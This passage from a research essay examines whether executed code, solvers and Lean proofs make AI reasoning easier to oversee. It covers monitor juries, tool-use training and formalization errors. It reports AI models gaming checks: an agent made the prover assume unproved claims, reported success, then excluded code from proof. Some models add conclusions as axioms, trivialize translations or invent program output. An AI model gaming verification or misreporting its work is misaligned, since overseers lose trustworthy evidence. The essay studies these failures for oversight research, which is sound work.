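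This estimate is crude because comments are a poor proxy for caught errors, and the agents may have improved enough to deserve more approvals. Reviewers could also grow used to AI reasoning in ordinary text and pay less attention to it, so only the extra loss of attention that execution causes should count against execution. Yu and colleagues didn't measure that extra loss.

All the rates in the calculation are illustrative and would have to be replaced with measurements. The 2% should come from error rates for each kind of step, since a model misreads questions more often than it gets multiplication wrong. For translation, *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) provides a benchmark of 3,234 pairs of English requirements and formal versions, labeled for whether they match. Measuring the 80% would require an experiment in which reviewers look for the same planted errors with and without executed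 steps. The experiment should also count false alarms, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares retrieved passages with AI-written explanations as aids for people checking AI answers against a document. Both saved time, but the explanations also made people rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones.

### Harmful code also runs exactly as written

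The first two arguments concern mistakes, but the third applies even when the program does exactly what the model intended. Suppose an agent runs a program that copies every customer's card number to an outside server. The execution record shows that the copy succeeded, but an overseer can't tell from the run whether it was a backup or a theft, because that depends on who owns the server and whether anyone asked for the copy.

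The padlock has the same limitation. A phishing site can have a secure connection and still steal the victim's password. According to iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*, Google argued that most phishing sites display the lock, and the FBI warned people in 2019 not to trust a site just because it has one.

A model can also weaken the check itself. In one of Philipp's projects, the agent couldn't prove some of the required claims, so it inserted instructions that made the prover assume them, then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded many parts of the code from proof. The prover worked correctly throughout, and it took a human reader to notice what the agent had done.

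Execution can still be useful against a misbehaving model despite this argument. Someone who reads the record of the card-number program can see where the numbers went, whatever the model wrote about its intentions. But that benefit comes from logging the model's actions and having someone inspect the log, and confirmation that the code ran adds nothing to it.

### Li and colleagues' four properties

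Li and colleagues, whose jury of models failed to grade security analyses accurately, make the most general argument against inferring oversight from faithfulness. They distinguish four properties that people often treat as one, and argue that each needs its own evidence. The last column applies their definitions to the syrup program.

| Property | Question | In the syrup example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can an observer see any reasoning? | Can the overseer open the three lines of code? |
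| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the reasoning reflect the computation behind the output? | Did these lines produce the dose? |
| Mechanistic localisability | Can researchers isolate a compact mechanism inside the model that controls the behaviour? | Which part of the model made it overlook the pounds? |
| Behavioural monitorability | Does a given monitor detect the target property better than a baseline on new cases? | Does a pharmacist notice that 25 ml is wrong? |

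Execution can settle the faithfulness question, but only for the lines that ran.

Their security study used 200 code-analysis tasks. The researchers first showed that simple classifiers trained on DeepSeek-14B's internal activations could detect whether the model's reasoning had, for example, identified a vulnerability. This was weak evidence of faithfulness, since classifiers that used only the text did about as well. The experiment that suppressed an internal signal gave better evidence, though the effect was only modestly larger than for random signals.

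The jury had a reference answer but labelled only 4 of the 16 incorrect analyses as incorrect, and it did worse than always answering "correct" would have. Stricter instructions, which required quotations from the code, led it to label almost nothing correct. A human expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the original human grades (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the jury scored about 0.15.

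The sample was only 59 analyses, and Li and colleagues deliberately included a high proportion of cases that the monitor gets wrong. On the simpler question of whether an analysis was fully correct, the jury scored 66% against a baseline of 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. The jurors were GPT-5.4, a smaller version of it and GPT-4.1, and Li and colleagues accept that newer models will probably do better.

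The reasoning was also free text with no executed steps, so the study is only indirect evidence about partly executed reasoning. Execution might well have helped in the null-character case, where the jury accepted a claim about an overflow that couldn't happen. Anyone who compiled the code and gave it such a string could have seen that it didn't overflow. Li and colleagues suggest running a reported exploit to check monitors that have become better than human graders.

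The second study used 398 multiple-choice questions and added a professor's endorsement of a wrong answer to one version of each. DeepSeek-14B gave the endorsed answer 112 times. In 48 of those cases, it had answered correctly without the endorsement. For example, it answered that a passage by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem concerned pilgrimage, but switched to trade routes when a "Stanford professor" endorsed that answer.

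GPT-5.4, used as a monitor, sorted swayed answers from unswayed ones without a mistake, but it had the correct answers and judged only 22 selected cases. The seven unsuccessful searches for a mechanism copied activations from the plain run into the hinted run to see whether the right answer would return.

This is weaker support for their position than the security study. Failing to find a mechanism doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and the reasoning mentioned the professor in 73% of the cases they examined.

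### Claiming only the covered steps

Defenders of execution can accept nearly all of this argument and reply that the problem is overclaiming. They would blame a designer who labels a whole answer "verified" when the interpreter ran only three lines of it.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* supports this reply. Its author had a Claude agent attack lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. More than 105 million test runs turned up no memory faults in the library's own code. They did reveal a serious one in the runtime, the underlying software that every Lean program relies on, and a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, for which nobody had proved anything. Someone who knew only that lean-zip was "verified" would have been surprised by both bugs, but an accurate list of what the proofs covered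 would have pointed straight to the places where they turned up.

Li and colleagues propose a "licensing statement" that would require designers to be this specific. Designers would name the property claimed and the material examined, then mark each link in the chain from the model to the overseer as supported by a test, unsupported by a test, or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if evidence supports every link it needs, conditionally licensed if some of those links are only assumed, and unlicensed if any of them is unsupported. Designers must also explain how someone could test each assumption.

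The statement below is for the correct syrup program and adapts Li and colleagues' links to partly executed reasoning. It assumes that the software has compared the answer with the execution record but that nobody has yet checked the program against the question.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and scope | The stated steps produced the volume in this one answer |
| Material examined | The program, the execution record and the final answer |
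| Question → program | Assumed. Test: a pharmacist compares every number and unit with the question |
| Program → result | Supported: the execution record shows that the three lines returned 11.34 |
| Result → answer | Supported: the answer gives 11.3 ml, which is 11.34 rounded |
| Display → pharmacist | Assumed. Test: measure how often pharmacists catch planted errors in this display |
| Licensed | "This program returned 11.34 ml, and the answer reports that result" |
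| Conditionally licensed | "11.3 ml is the right volume for this child" |
| Conditionally licensed | "A pharmacist would catch a wrong dose" |

If the model had overlooked that the weight was in pounds, the designer could still claim that the program returned 25 ml. But once the pharmacist compared the units, the first link would lose its support, and the designer could no longer present 25 ml as the right volume. Reporting 13.1 ml would instead have broken the link from the program's result to the answer.

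Explicit labels may help readers too. When Pennycook and colleagues stamped fact-checked headlines either "TRUE" or "FALSE", people were willing to share 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines, slightly fewer than when no headlines were stamped. An interface could likewise mark the pounds-to-kilograms conversion "not checked against the question" and leave the arithmetic marked "executed".

But readers can still misread an accurate description. In one of Bronder's trials, Claude Opus 5 adopted a wrong colour code in 15 of 24 cases when a field in the tool result marked it "unchecked", compared with 14 without the field. And people who had noticed that the padlock was missing felt reassured about buying from the shop when von Zezschwitz and colleagues showed them Chrome's more detailed panel, which stated only that the connection was secure.

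## The case that free tool-using models will displace constrained designs

Constrained designs, in which the answer has to pass through executed steps, help overseers only if people use them. Some people expect that hardly anyone will, because a model that is free to choose between prose and code can do whatever a constrained one does. It can translate the whole question into code, run the program and copy out the result, or use another method when that would work better. Developers who train for correct answers and customers who want the most capable model will therefore both choose the free one.

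Suppose constrained designs stopped half of the errors that now get past reviewers, but produced only 2% of answers. If those errors were equally common across all answers, the designs would prevent 1% of them.

### From chess programs to reasoning models

The argument draws on *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers who had encoded human understanding of chess lost out to the massive search that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Each time, building in knowledge helped at first, but then progress levelled off.

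A fixed sequence of translation, execution and reporting is a human idea of how reasoning should go, so Sutton's lesson suggests that it will lose too. The lesson counts against a designer deciding in advance when the model must use the logic solver, but not against the solver itself. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and the solver is a search program.

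Gwern Branwen makes a related argument about markets in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay compares "tool AIs", which only provide information, with "agent AIs", which act. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route and leaves the driving to someone else. Branwen's "trivial proof" that agents win is that an agent can always refrain from acting, so it can match any tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. The case for free tool-using models has the same form, except that the optional part is prose instead of action.

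Branwen also points out that human checks are slow. If a person's review takes half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. The owner then has a strong reason to remove the person. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow or stop this, but expects the pressure to remain.

The point about speed applies less well to partly executed reasoning. An interpreter can work out a syrup dose in a fraction of a second, so most of the delay comes from human review. If execution leaves reviewers less to check, it shortens the slowest step. In the trading example, halving review time would make the whole system a third faster (1 / 0.75 = 1.33), and some customers might pay for that.

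Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) makes the opposing case. Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI tools for reasoning, wanted developers to supervise a system's reasoning process more than its outcomes. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Ought gives two reasons to build AI the same way. For some questions, such as the effects of a policy over 30 years, outcomes arrive too late to train on. And for a system trained on measured outcomes, corrupting the measurement may eventually become easier than doing the job.

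Yet Ought concedes much of the competitive argument. Researchers in vision and language began with structured systems and replaced them with ones trained end to end, which score much better on standard benchmarks. Ought also describes how a structured system can lose its structure when developers adjust all its components to raise one overall score. Each component starts with a clear job, but eventually nobody can say what any of them does by itself.

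Training can change the translator but not the interpreter. If developers reward the translator only for correct final answers, it may learn to write the answer directly into the program.

Structured systems also aren't always easier to oversee. A pipeline with thousands of lines of hand-written code can fail in ways nobody foresaw, and its developers might have spent their time better specifying the outcome they wanted.

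### What training on outcomes rewards

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, describe a simple way to train a free tool-using model on competition maths.

1. The model receives a problem and an instruction to combine reasoning with programs. It starts writing text and code.
2. When the model finishes a block of code, the surrounding software pauses it and runs the block in an isolated environment.
3. The software inserts the result into the model's context. If the code failed, it inserts the last line of the error message.
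4. The model continues from there until it gives a final answer or writes more code. By default, the software runs only one program per answer and ignores any others.
5. The software compares the final answer with the known solution and awards 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it wrote in the better ones. An attempt with reward *r* gets a score of (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, both calculated from the rewards of all 16 attempts. If four attempts are right, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each correct attempt scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

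That score applies to everything the model wrote during the attempt, and training leaves out only the interpreter's output. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer came from the code, so a model that ignores its program and guesses correctly gets the same score as one that takes its answer from the program.

The model still learned to run code, because running code helped it get answers right. The share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps. Li, Zou and Liu also tried deducting 0.5 from the reward when code failed to run. The penalty didn't improve accuracy, and they suspect it encouraged the model to write programs too simple to be useful.

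### Large gains in maths, smaller ones elsewhere

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on a 32-billion-parameter model. The model first learned from worked examples that included code, then trained on outcomes alone. It scored 67% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, compared with 40% for a version trained for longer without code.

Its responses also shrank during the outcome training, from around 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 6,000, because a few lines of code could replace a long written calculation. By the end, nearly 98% of its responses contained code, and it wrote almost five times as many lines of code as before. An overseer would have had less prose and more code to read.

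This success was harder to repeat outside maths. For *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 144 reasoning and planning tasks, trained models on 107 and tested them on the other 37. Their best model improved from 44.1% to 72.4% on the test tasks, slightly ahead of GPT-4o with its own code interpreter (70.9%). But most of the improvement came from imitating 6,500 successful examples. Standard outcome training then added only 3.4 points on average across three model sizes.

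The benefit shrank as Chen and colleagues added tasks, from 27.4 points with one task to 3.3 with 107. In outcome training, a model learns from the difference between its good and bad attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p*, the variance of its results is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. With so many tasks, many problems were too easy or too hard for the model to learn from. Chen and colleagues raised the benefit to 9.3 points by starting with the problems on which the model's results varied most.

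Free tool use also helped more with some kinds of maths than others. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, found little improvement on geometry. They also found that code that crashed sometimes helped, because the error message made the model reconsider. But code that ran with a logical mistake could harm performance, so code that runs without errors can apparently mislead the model as well as its overseers.

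### Being able to choose and choosing well

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) gives a formal version of the claim that a free model can do more. It compares the responses a text-only model and the same model with an interpreter can each produce with probability above some small ε.

The tool-using model can produce any response the text-only model can, because it can simply never call the tool. It can also produce some responses that the text-only model almost never will. Suppose the answer depends on a string of *m* bits that a black box generates at random for each new input. A model with access to the box can look up the string, but a model without access has to guess it, which makes it 2^*m* times less likely to produce the same response. For 256 bits, that factor is about 10^77.

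Real problems rarely involve such a box, so Lin and Xu add a practical argument about length. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of code, while checking them one at a time in prose would take far more text than fits in any model's context.

This proof doesn't mention constrained designs, but its first part extends to them easily. A free model can always follow the same translate-and-run procedure, so its best possible performance is at least as good as that of a constrained design. But a model may not reach its best possible performance. It may do worse with a tool than without one, even if it could ignore the tool without loss.

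Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*. They gave Qwen3-30B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, access to Python on a set of hard maths problems. The model hardly used Python, but having access to it disrupted the model's reasoning and lowered its accuracy from 66.0% to 58.0%.

When the model did run code, it often did so too late. In one counting problem, its written working produced 2420/32 = 75.625, which can't be a count because it isn't a whole number. The model then ran a single program that contained the same mistaken assumptions and dropped the fraction without giving an error. It answered 75, but the right answer was 88. An overseer who saw that the model had checked its answer in Python would have trusted the answer more, even though the check added no evidence that it was right.

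Training fixed much of this. Cheng and colleagues had the model imitate a stronger one that ran many short programs, then rewarded it only for correct answers to very difficult problems. They didn't reward tool calls, partly because the model might learn to make them just to collect the reward. The resulting model, TRICE-30B, scored 99.2% on the 2025 AIME, and a version with 4 billion parameters scored 96.7%. In the counting problem, TRICE-30B used code throughout and found 88.

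When the smaller model learned only from examples with code, its accuracy without a tool fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It had begun to write programs in its reasoning and make up their output. Adding examples of ordinary prose reasoning raised its accuracy to 49.0%. Invented output can look like real output in a transcript, so an overseer of a free model needs an execution record to know whether any code ran.

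The benefits also varied in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026), which kept the reward for final answers but started training from examples in which a model verified intermediate results and abandoned failed attempts. This helped two of three models, adding 10.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the outcome-training stage, but Qwen3-8B did worse than with standard training.

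These results support the competitive argument for maths, where problems have known answers and developers can generate rewards easily. They support it less for work such as legal or medical advice, where a correct answer may be hard to define and slow to confirm. In those fields, developers can't rely on outcome training to teach models when running code is worthwhile.

### Whether the constraint costs accuracy

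The competitive argument also depends on constrained designs being worse at something customers care about. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* with six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to schedule meetings, plan trips or solve logic puzzles, in four sets of 100 problems. Each model either answered directly or wrote a program, in ordinary Python or for the Z3 solver, to find the answer. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times.

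Translation did worse than answering directly in 15 of the 24 pairings of model and problem set, according to the paper's summary, though the separate counts (12 of 16 for reasoning models and 4 of 8 for the others) add up to 16. Translation did consistently worse at planning trips, but it helped Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 plan meetings. It also helped the weakest model, Qwen2.5.

Amonkar and colleagues didn't find the advantage that translation had been expected to have on complicated problems, where describing a problem takes much less work than searching through every possible solution. In 10 of 12 pairings, accuracy with Python was less than half as high on the problems with the most constraints as on those with the fewest.

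Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, reached a more favourable result for longer chains of deduction. They first repeated the kind of comparison that had favoured solvers in 2023, when Logic-LM improved GPT-4's accuracy by about 12 points on two benchmarks. With four newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the effect of adding a solver on average accuracy across three benchmarks ranged from a loss of 0.25 points to a gain of 0.63. The newer models were already close to perfect without a solver.

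Wang and colleagues then generated problems that needed up to 17 steps. Prose reasoning and the solver did about equally well on problems of up to five steps, but the solver did better on longer ones.

| Problem | Effect of translating for a program or solver |
|---|---|
| Trip planning | Consistently worse than direct answers |
| Meeting planning | Better for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 |
| Deduction benchmarks, newer models | Between 1 point worse and about 2 points better |
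| Generated deduction problems, 6–9 steps | 5 points better |
| Generated deduction problems, 10–13 steps | 8 points better |
| Generated deduction problems, 14–17 steps | 14 points better |

On the longest problems, the solver arrangement kept 76.7% of the accuracy it had on the shortest, while prose reasoning kept 62.2%. Irrelevant rules and facts also lowered accuracy less when a solver did the deduction.

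The generated problems probably favor the solver. Wang and colleagues created them as formal logic and then turned them into simple English, so a faithful translation back into logic always existed. The models that translated also saw three examples, while the models that reasoned in prose saw none. But the models got only one attempt at each translation, and earlier systems had improved results by letting the model correct its formulas.

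The two studies are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the translation or the reasoning is harder. A deduction problem with 15 short rules is easy to translate but takes a long time to work through. Planning a trip with awkward flight connections and fixed dates gives a model more chances to get a constraint wrong, and a model that writes ordinary Python also has to design the search. This is the same trade-off as in the ten-step calculation.

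Stronger models translate better, but they also reason further without help, so the five-step mark from 2025 models is unlikely to hold for current ones.

Neither study shows whether constrained designs outperform free tool-using models, because both compared compulsory translation only with reasoning that used no tools. A free model could get the better result on both problems by answering the trip question directly and sending the 15-step deduction to a solver. But it would have to recognise which approach suited each problem, and Cheng and colleagues' untrained models could not ignore a tool even when they weren't using it.

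Amonkar and colleagues also report evidence that outcome training can weaken a constrained design. They read 160 reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had produced while writing programs. Fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's traces were mainly about the code. In many of the others, the model tried to solve the problem itself, and sometimes it then wrote a program containing only its answer. They suggest that models do this because their training rewards them for reaching solutions. Ought had predicted this loss of structure. A company could keep selling a "solver-backed" product while the model solved more and more of the problems without the solver.

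### Training for reasoning that others can follow

If outcome training makes a model's stated reasoning less consistent with its answer, developers could add a reward for consistency. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called REMUL. One model, the speaker, reasons its way to an answer. The training software cuts off the reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and gives each part to three other models, the listeners, which continue from there. The speaker earns a point each time a listener reaches the speaker's answer, up to nine points.

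The speaker gets this reward even if the answer is wrong, so it encourages clear reasoning but not necessarily correct reasoning. Sivakumaran and colleagues measured faithfulness partly by how often a model acknowledged a planted hint that had changed its answer. Training on the listeners' reward alone raised this rate by 4.1 points for Qwen3-14B and 3.7 for Phi-4, but lowered accuracy by 3.2 and 2.2 points. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy by 2.9 points on average and lowered acknowledgement of hints by 1.8.

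Adding the two rewards together stalled progress on correctness. REMUL instead trains the speaker on the listeners' reward first, then teaches it correct answers in a separate stage that applies no direct training signal to the written reasoning. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 both acknowledged hints 2.5 points more often than before training, and their accuracy rose by 1.8 and 1.5 points respectively.

So developers don't always have to give up accuracy for more faithful reasoning. In an older example, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that rewarding each correct step worked significantly better on a maths benchmark than rewarding only the final answer, even when OpenAI judged the models by their final answers.

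REMUL's gains were small, though, and the method doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Sivakumaran and colleagues call it "soft execution" because other language models, rather than an interpreter, carry out the reasoning. Three listeners with the same blind spot could all follow the speaker's reasoning to the same answer of 25 ml of syrup. Sivakumaran and colleagues chose this approach partly because running reasoning as real code ensures faithfulness but can limit what a model can do.

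### Tying the answer to the code

Defenders of execution can point out that free models run plenty of code. If 98% of responses contain programs, as ReTool's did, overseers will get executed steps whether or not anyone builds a constrained design. But without that design, the answer doesn't have to follow from those steps. A free model can run the syrup program, get 11.34 and still write 13.1 ml, or choose a dose first and run code afterwards to support it.

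That loss is smaller than one would expect from the competitive argument. The surrounding software has to run the code anyway, so it can also record the execution and compare the record with the answer. Checking is hard when the final answer combines several results with prose, because no simple comparison will show whether the model combined them properly.

Some customers may also pay for designs that tie the answer to the written reasoning. The research organization Ought expected people to switch to supervising the process for the most important uses if early advanced systems caused trouble, and thought that transparency laws might help. A hospital that has to explain a wrong dose to a court has more reason to want a traceable calculation than a student doing homework does. Such customers may accept slightly lower accuracy or higher costs, a tradeoff sometimes called a "monitorability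 tax". Customers who want mathematical proofs don't have to make this tradeoff, because some of the most capable systems already supply proofs checked in Lean.

But Ought made this prediction in 2022, and it depended on developers having a workable alternative ready. A regulator can't easily require a constrained design that plans trips badly or handles only formal logic.

A narrower rule would be easier to adopt. It would let the model reason freely but require execution for the claims on which a decision depends. In a pharmacy, for example, the software could copy the dose directly from the execution record, so that the model could not change 11.34 to 13.1. The software could also reject a program that consisted only of `volume_ml = 11.34`, by requiring the program to start from the child's weight, the unit of weight, the dose per kilogram and the strength of the syrup.

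This rule removes very little of the model's freedom. The model can still use prose to work out what the question means, try several methods and check whether the result is plausible. If it thinks the program's output is wrong, it can correct the program and run it again. The rule would reduce accuracy only when the model knew the right dose but couldn't write a program to calculate it, which should be rare for a three-line calculation.

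The rule would help less with the landlord and the scratched floor, because a tenant would probably dispute the scratch and not the arithmetic.

### Evidence that would decide the matter

The most direct evidence of whether constrained designs will survive would be the share of answers in medicine, finance and similar fields that must pass through executed steps, measured over several years. Benchmark scores can't show this because they don't record what people buy. Customers' choices when a more accurate unconstrained model comes out would be especially informative. The competitive argument is right about hospitals if they drop the constraint at the first opportunity, but the guarantee has a market if they keep the constrained system or ask for the same constraint in the new model.

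Contracts and regulations would provide earlier evidence. A purchaser can ask for an execution record or, more strictly, require that the answer come from it. The difference in price between the two would show how much purchasers value the stricter requirement.

An experiment could measure how tying a model's reasoning to execution affects accuracy and cost. Researchers would run one current model with no tools, with compulsory translation, with free use of tools, and with free use plus compulsory execution for decisive claims. They would need tasks that varied separately in how hard they were to translate and how many steps they took to solve. If free use plus compulsory execution matched free use alone on accuracy and cost, competition would give developers no reason to avoid the requirement.

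Developers of free models could also report how often the final answer matches the last relevant result in the execution record, and which was right when the two differed. If they nearly always match, requiring a match would change few answers. If they often differ and the final answer is usually right, the freedom to depart from the program is valuable, and customers who require a match will get less accurate answers.

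## Can overseers trust the translation into code or logic?

Unconstrained models that run code and constrained designs both depend on the translation of the question into code or logic. The interpreter can't check that translation because it isn't given the question.

Take a small puzzle. Everyone who works on the ward has had a flu vaccine, and Dana visited the ward. Has Dana had a flu vaccine? Nobody can tell from this, but a model could give Lean the following file:

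```
axiom Person : Type
axiom Dana : Person
axiom WorksOnWard : Person → Prop
axiom Vaccinated : Person → Prop
axiom h1 : ∀ x, WorksOnWard x → Vaccinated x
axiom h2 : WorksOnWard Dana
theorem answer : Vaccinated Dana := h1 Dana h2
```

Axioms are statements that Lean takes as given. Lean correctly accepts this proof because the conclusion follows from `h1` and `h2`. The mistake is in `h2`, since Dana only visited. Lean can't detect this because it treats `WorksOnWard` as an arbitrary name, and it would accept the same proof if the name were `Q7`.

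### Four kinds of error

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts translation errors into four groups. An error from any group could produce a valid proof that Dana is vaccinated.

| Error | In the ward puzzle | Why the proof succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslated premise | "Visited the ward" becomes "works on the ward" | The rule now applies to Dana |
| Invented premise | A new axiom states that visitors have had the vaccine too | Dana is a visitor |
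| Omitted premise or condition | The rule loses "who works on the ward" and covers everyone | Dana is someone |
| Contradictory premises | One axiom states that Dana visited, another that Dana didn't | Anything follows from a contradiction |

Premises that a model invents can be hard to object to, because many are true. For example, a hospital may well vaccinate its visitors. *Know Your Limits* tested models on real contracts and found that they frequently rely on assumptions that aren't in the text.

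"Every lock has a key that opens it" is a much weaker claim than "one key opens every lock", but their logical formulas differ only in the order of the quantifiers. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) list swapping quantifiers among four common translation errors that pass Lean's basic checks. They report that 19% of one leading translator's output on graduate-level analysis did not keep the original meaning. That is above the 13.2% at which translation errors cancelled the gain from execution in the ten-step calculation, though that calculation used illustrative rates.

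Experts also make these errors. *Ground False* audited 367 Lean translations that serve as reference answers in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, and judged 204 of them (56%) unfaithful. Of those, 104 were mathematically false. An overseer therefore can't assume that a translation is right just because specialists published it.

### Whether models exploit the gap

A model that writes both the axioms and the proof could choose axioms that make the proof easy. Kim and colleagues call a translation error "formalization gaming" if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not, whether or not the model intended the error.

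The researchers tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, 203 from the FOLIO collection and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem gives some premises in English and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The models had to make up predicates like `WorksOnWard` for every problem, with no library of agreed definitions to limit their choices.

At first, each model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof in a single pass and could revise its work if Lean reported an error. Kim and colleagues then pressured the models by telling them which answer to prove, running each problem once for "true" and once for "false". In a harsher version, they also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough and removed the example in which a model admits failure.

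Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, including some that listed the axioms but offered no proof. When the models could choose their answer, they chose "uncertain" in 27–43% of cases. When they answered "true" or "false", they were right 94–98% of the time. When told to prove something that didn't follow, they mostly reported failure. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models did not systematically game the task when they did all of it in one pass.

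The pressure had some effect, though. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 judge the translations behind 124 wrong answers, and it found 17 of 49 unfaithful when the model had received the hint and 12 of 75 when it had not.

The judge considered the other 95 translations faithful, but a valid proof from faithful axioms can't establish something that doesn't follow from the premises. So either the problem or its answer key was faulty, the model's final answer didn't match its proof, or the judge missed an error. Kim and colleagues did find eight faulty problems in FOLIO, seven of them with contradictory premises, such as that James works in the lab and that he doesn't. But the judge was also unreliable, missing six errors in 50 cases that were checked by hand. It also missed an error in which DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, even though the model's reasoning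 mentioned the substitution.

### Locking the translation first

As a precaution, Kim and colleagues made the model finish the translation before it started the proof. The model first wrote a file containing the axioms and the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. It then received this file and the original English, with instructions to supply the proof without changing the axioms or theorem.

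GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues excluded two of these because the puzzles were faulty and classified the other 105. In 59, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. In 17 it was common knowledge, in 13 it had no basis in the text or in common sense, and in 12 it created a contradiction. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in only some runs, the runs with added axioms took 2.06 attempts on average and the others took 1.31. GPT-5 therefore seems to have added axioms after ordinary attempts at a proof had failed.

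An overseer can easily detect every added line with a simple program that compares the two files. DeepSeek-R1 altered the axioms in only two runs. Its errors were already in the translation when the first stage ended, so the two files matched and the comparison did not reveal them.

Locking the translation also made the answers less accurate.

| Model and problems | Accuracy, one pass | Accuracy, two stages | "True" or "false" answers that were right, one pass | The same, two stages |
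|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, FOLIO | 85.3% | 69.9% | 93.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5, Multi-LogiEval | 72.2% | 59.1% | 98.2% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, FOLIO | 86.6% | 76.4% | 93.9% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Multi-LogiEval | 70.5% | 65.7% | 96.7% | 82.8% |

These figures exclude files that didn't compile, whose share rose from about 2% to 18% for GPT-5 on FOLIO. In the two-stage design, nearly three in ten of GPT-5's "true" and "false" answers on FOLIO were wrong, even though Lean had accepted a proof for each one. The right answer was "uncertain" in 90 of these 111 errors.

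Some of this loss may come from how Kim and colleagues set up the two stages. The model had to translate without working out what the proof would need, and it couldn't revise a translation that turned out to be unusable. The translations also varied more between runs. For example, one run translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a claim about somebody, and another translated it as a claim about everybody.

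### The medals in Tokyo

The two models went wrong in different ways on case 177 in FOLIO. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The question is whether the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games, and the answer in the key is "true". A formal proof needs the unstated rule that whoever won the most medals at the place where the games were held won the most medals at the games.

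GPT-5 translated the premise as `WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo` and the conclusion as `WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics`. No rule connected the two predicates, so the proof failed. GPT-5 then added the conclusion itself as an axiom instead of adding the missing rule, and Lean accepted the file. GPT-5 then answered "uncertain" and described the axiom as illegitimate.

DeepSeek-R1 translated both the premise and the conclusion as `wonMostMedals US lastOlympic`. It wrote in its reasoning that this translation "would make the theorem trivial", but used it anyway and answered "true". Both stages had the same axioms, and the judge found nothing wrong.

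A grader who checked only the answers would mark DeepSeek-R1 right and GPT-5 wrong, although GPT-5 had translated the premise more literally and reported that it had no legitimate proof. DeepSeek-R1's interpretation is sensible, since most people would take "in Tokyo" to mean "at the Tokyo Games". But it leaves the overseer with almost no guarantee, because the model made the puzzle's one real inference while translating, and Lean verified only that a statement implies itself.

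Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may mistranslate less often. Lean would be no better at noticing when they did.

### When the translator corrects mistakes

Some systems check reasoning that a model has already written by translating each step into Lean and seeing whether Lean can prove it. The translator must preserve mistakes. If the model wrote that 2 × 54 = 118, the Lean version has to contain 118, or Lean can't reject the step.

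Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested whether translators do this. They distinguish three ways in which a translation can be unfaithful:

- **Error induction:** a correct step becomes a false formal statement.
- **Silent correction:** an incorrect step becomes a true formal statement.
- **Semantic drift:** the formal statement is true or false as it should be, but it means something else.

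A translator that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every incorrect step into 0 = 1 would never introduce or correct an error, but it would lose the content of every step.

Cornish and colleagues started with 1,179 written solutions that human experts had found free of errors, on problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad maths. They split the solutions into 12,784 steps and had GPT-5.2 subtly alter each step to make it false. Three models judged that 97.8% of the alterations had worked, and a human check of 219 alterations largely confirmed this. Eight systems then translated both versions of every step, and a separate model tried to prove each translation and its negation.

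From the results, Cornish and colleagues calculate a lower bound on how often a system is unfaithful:

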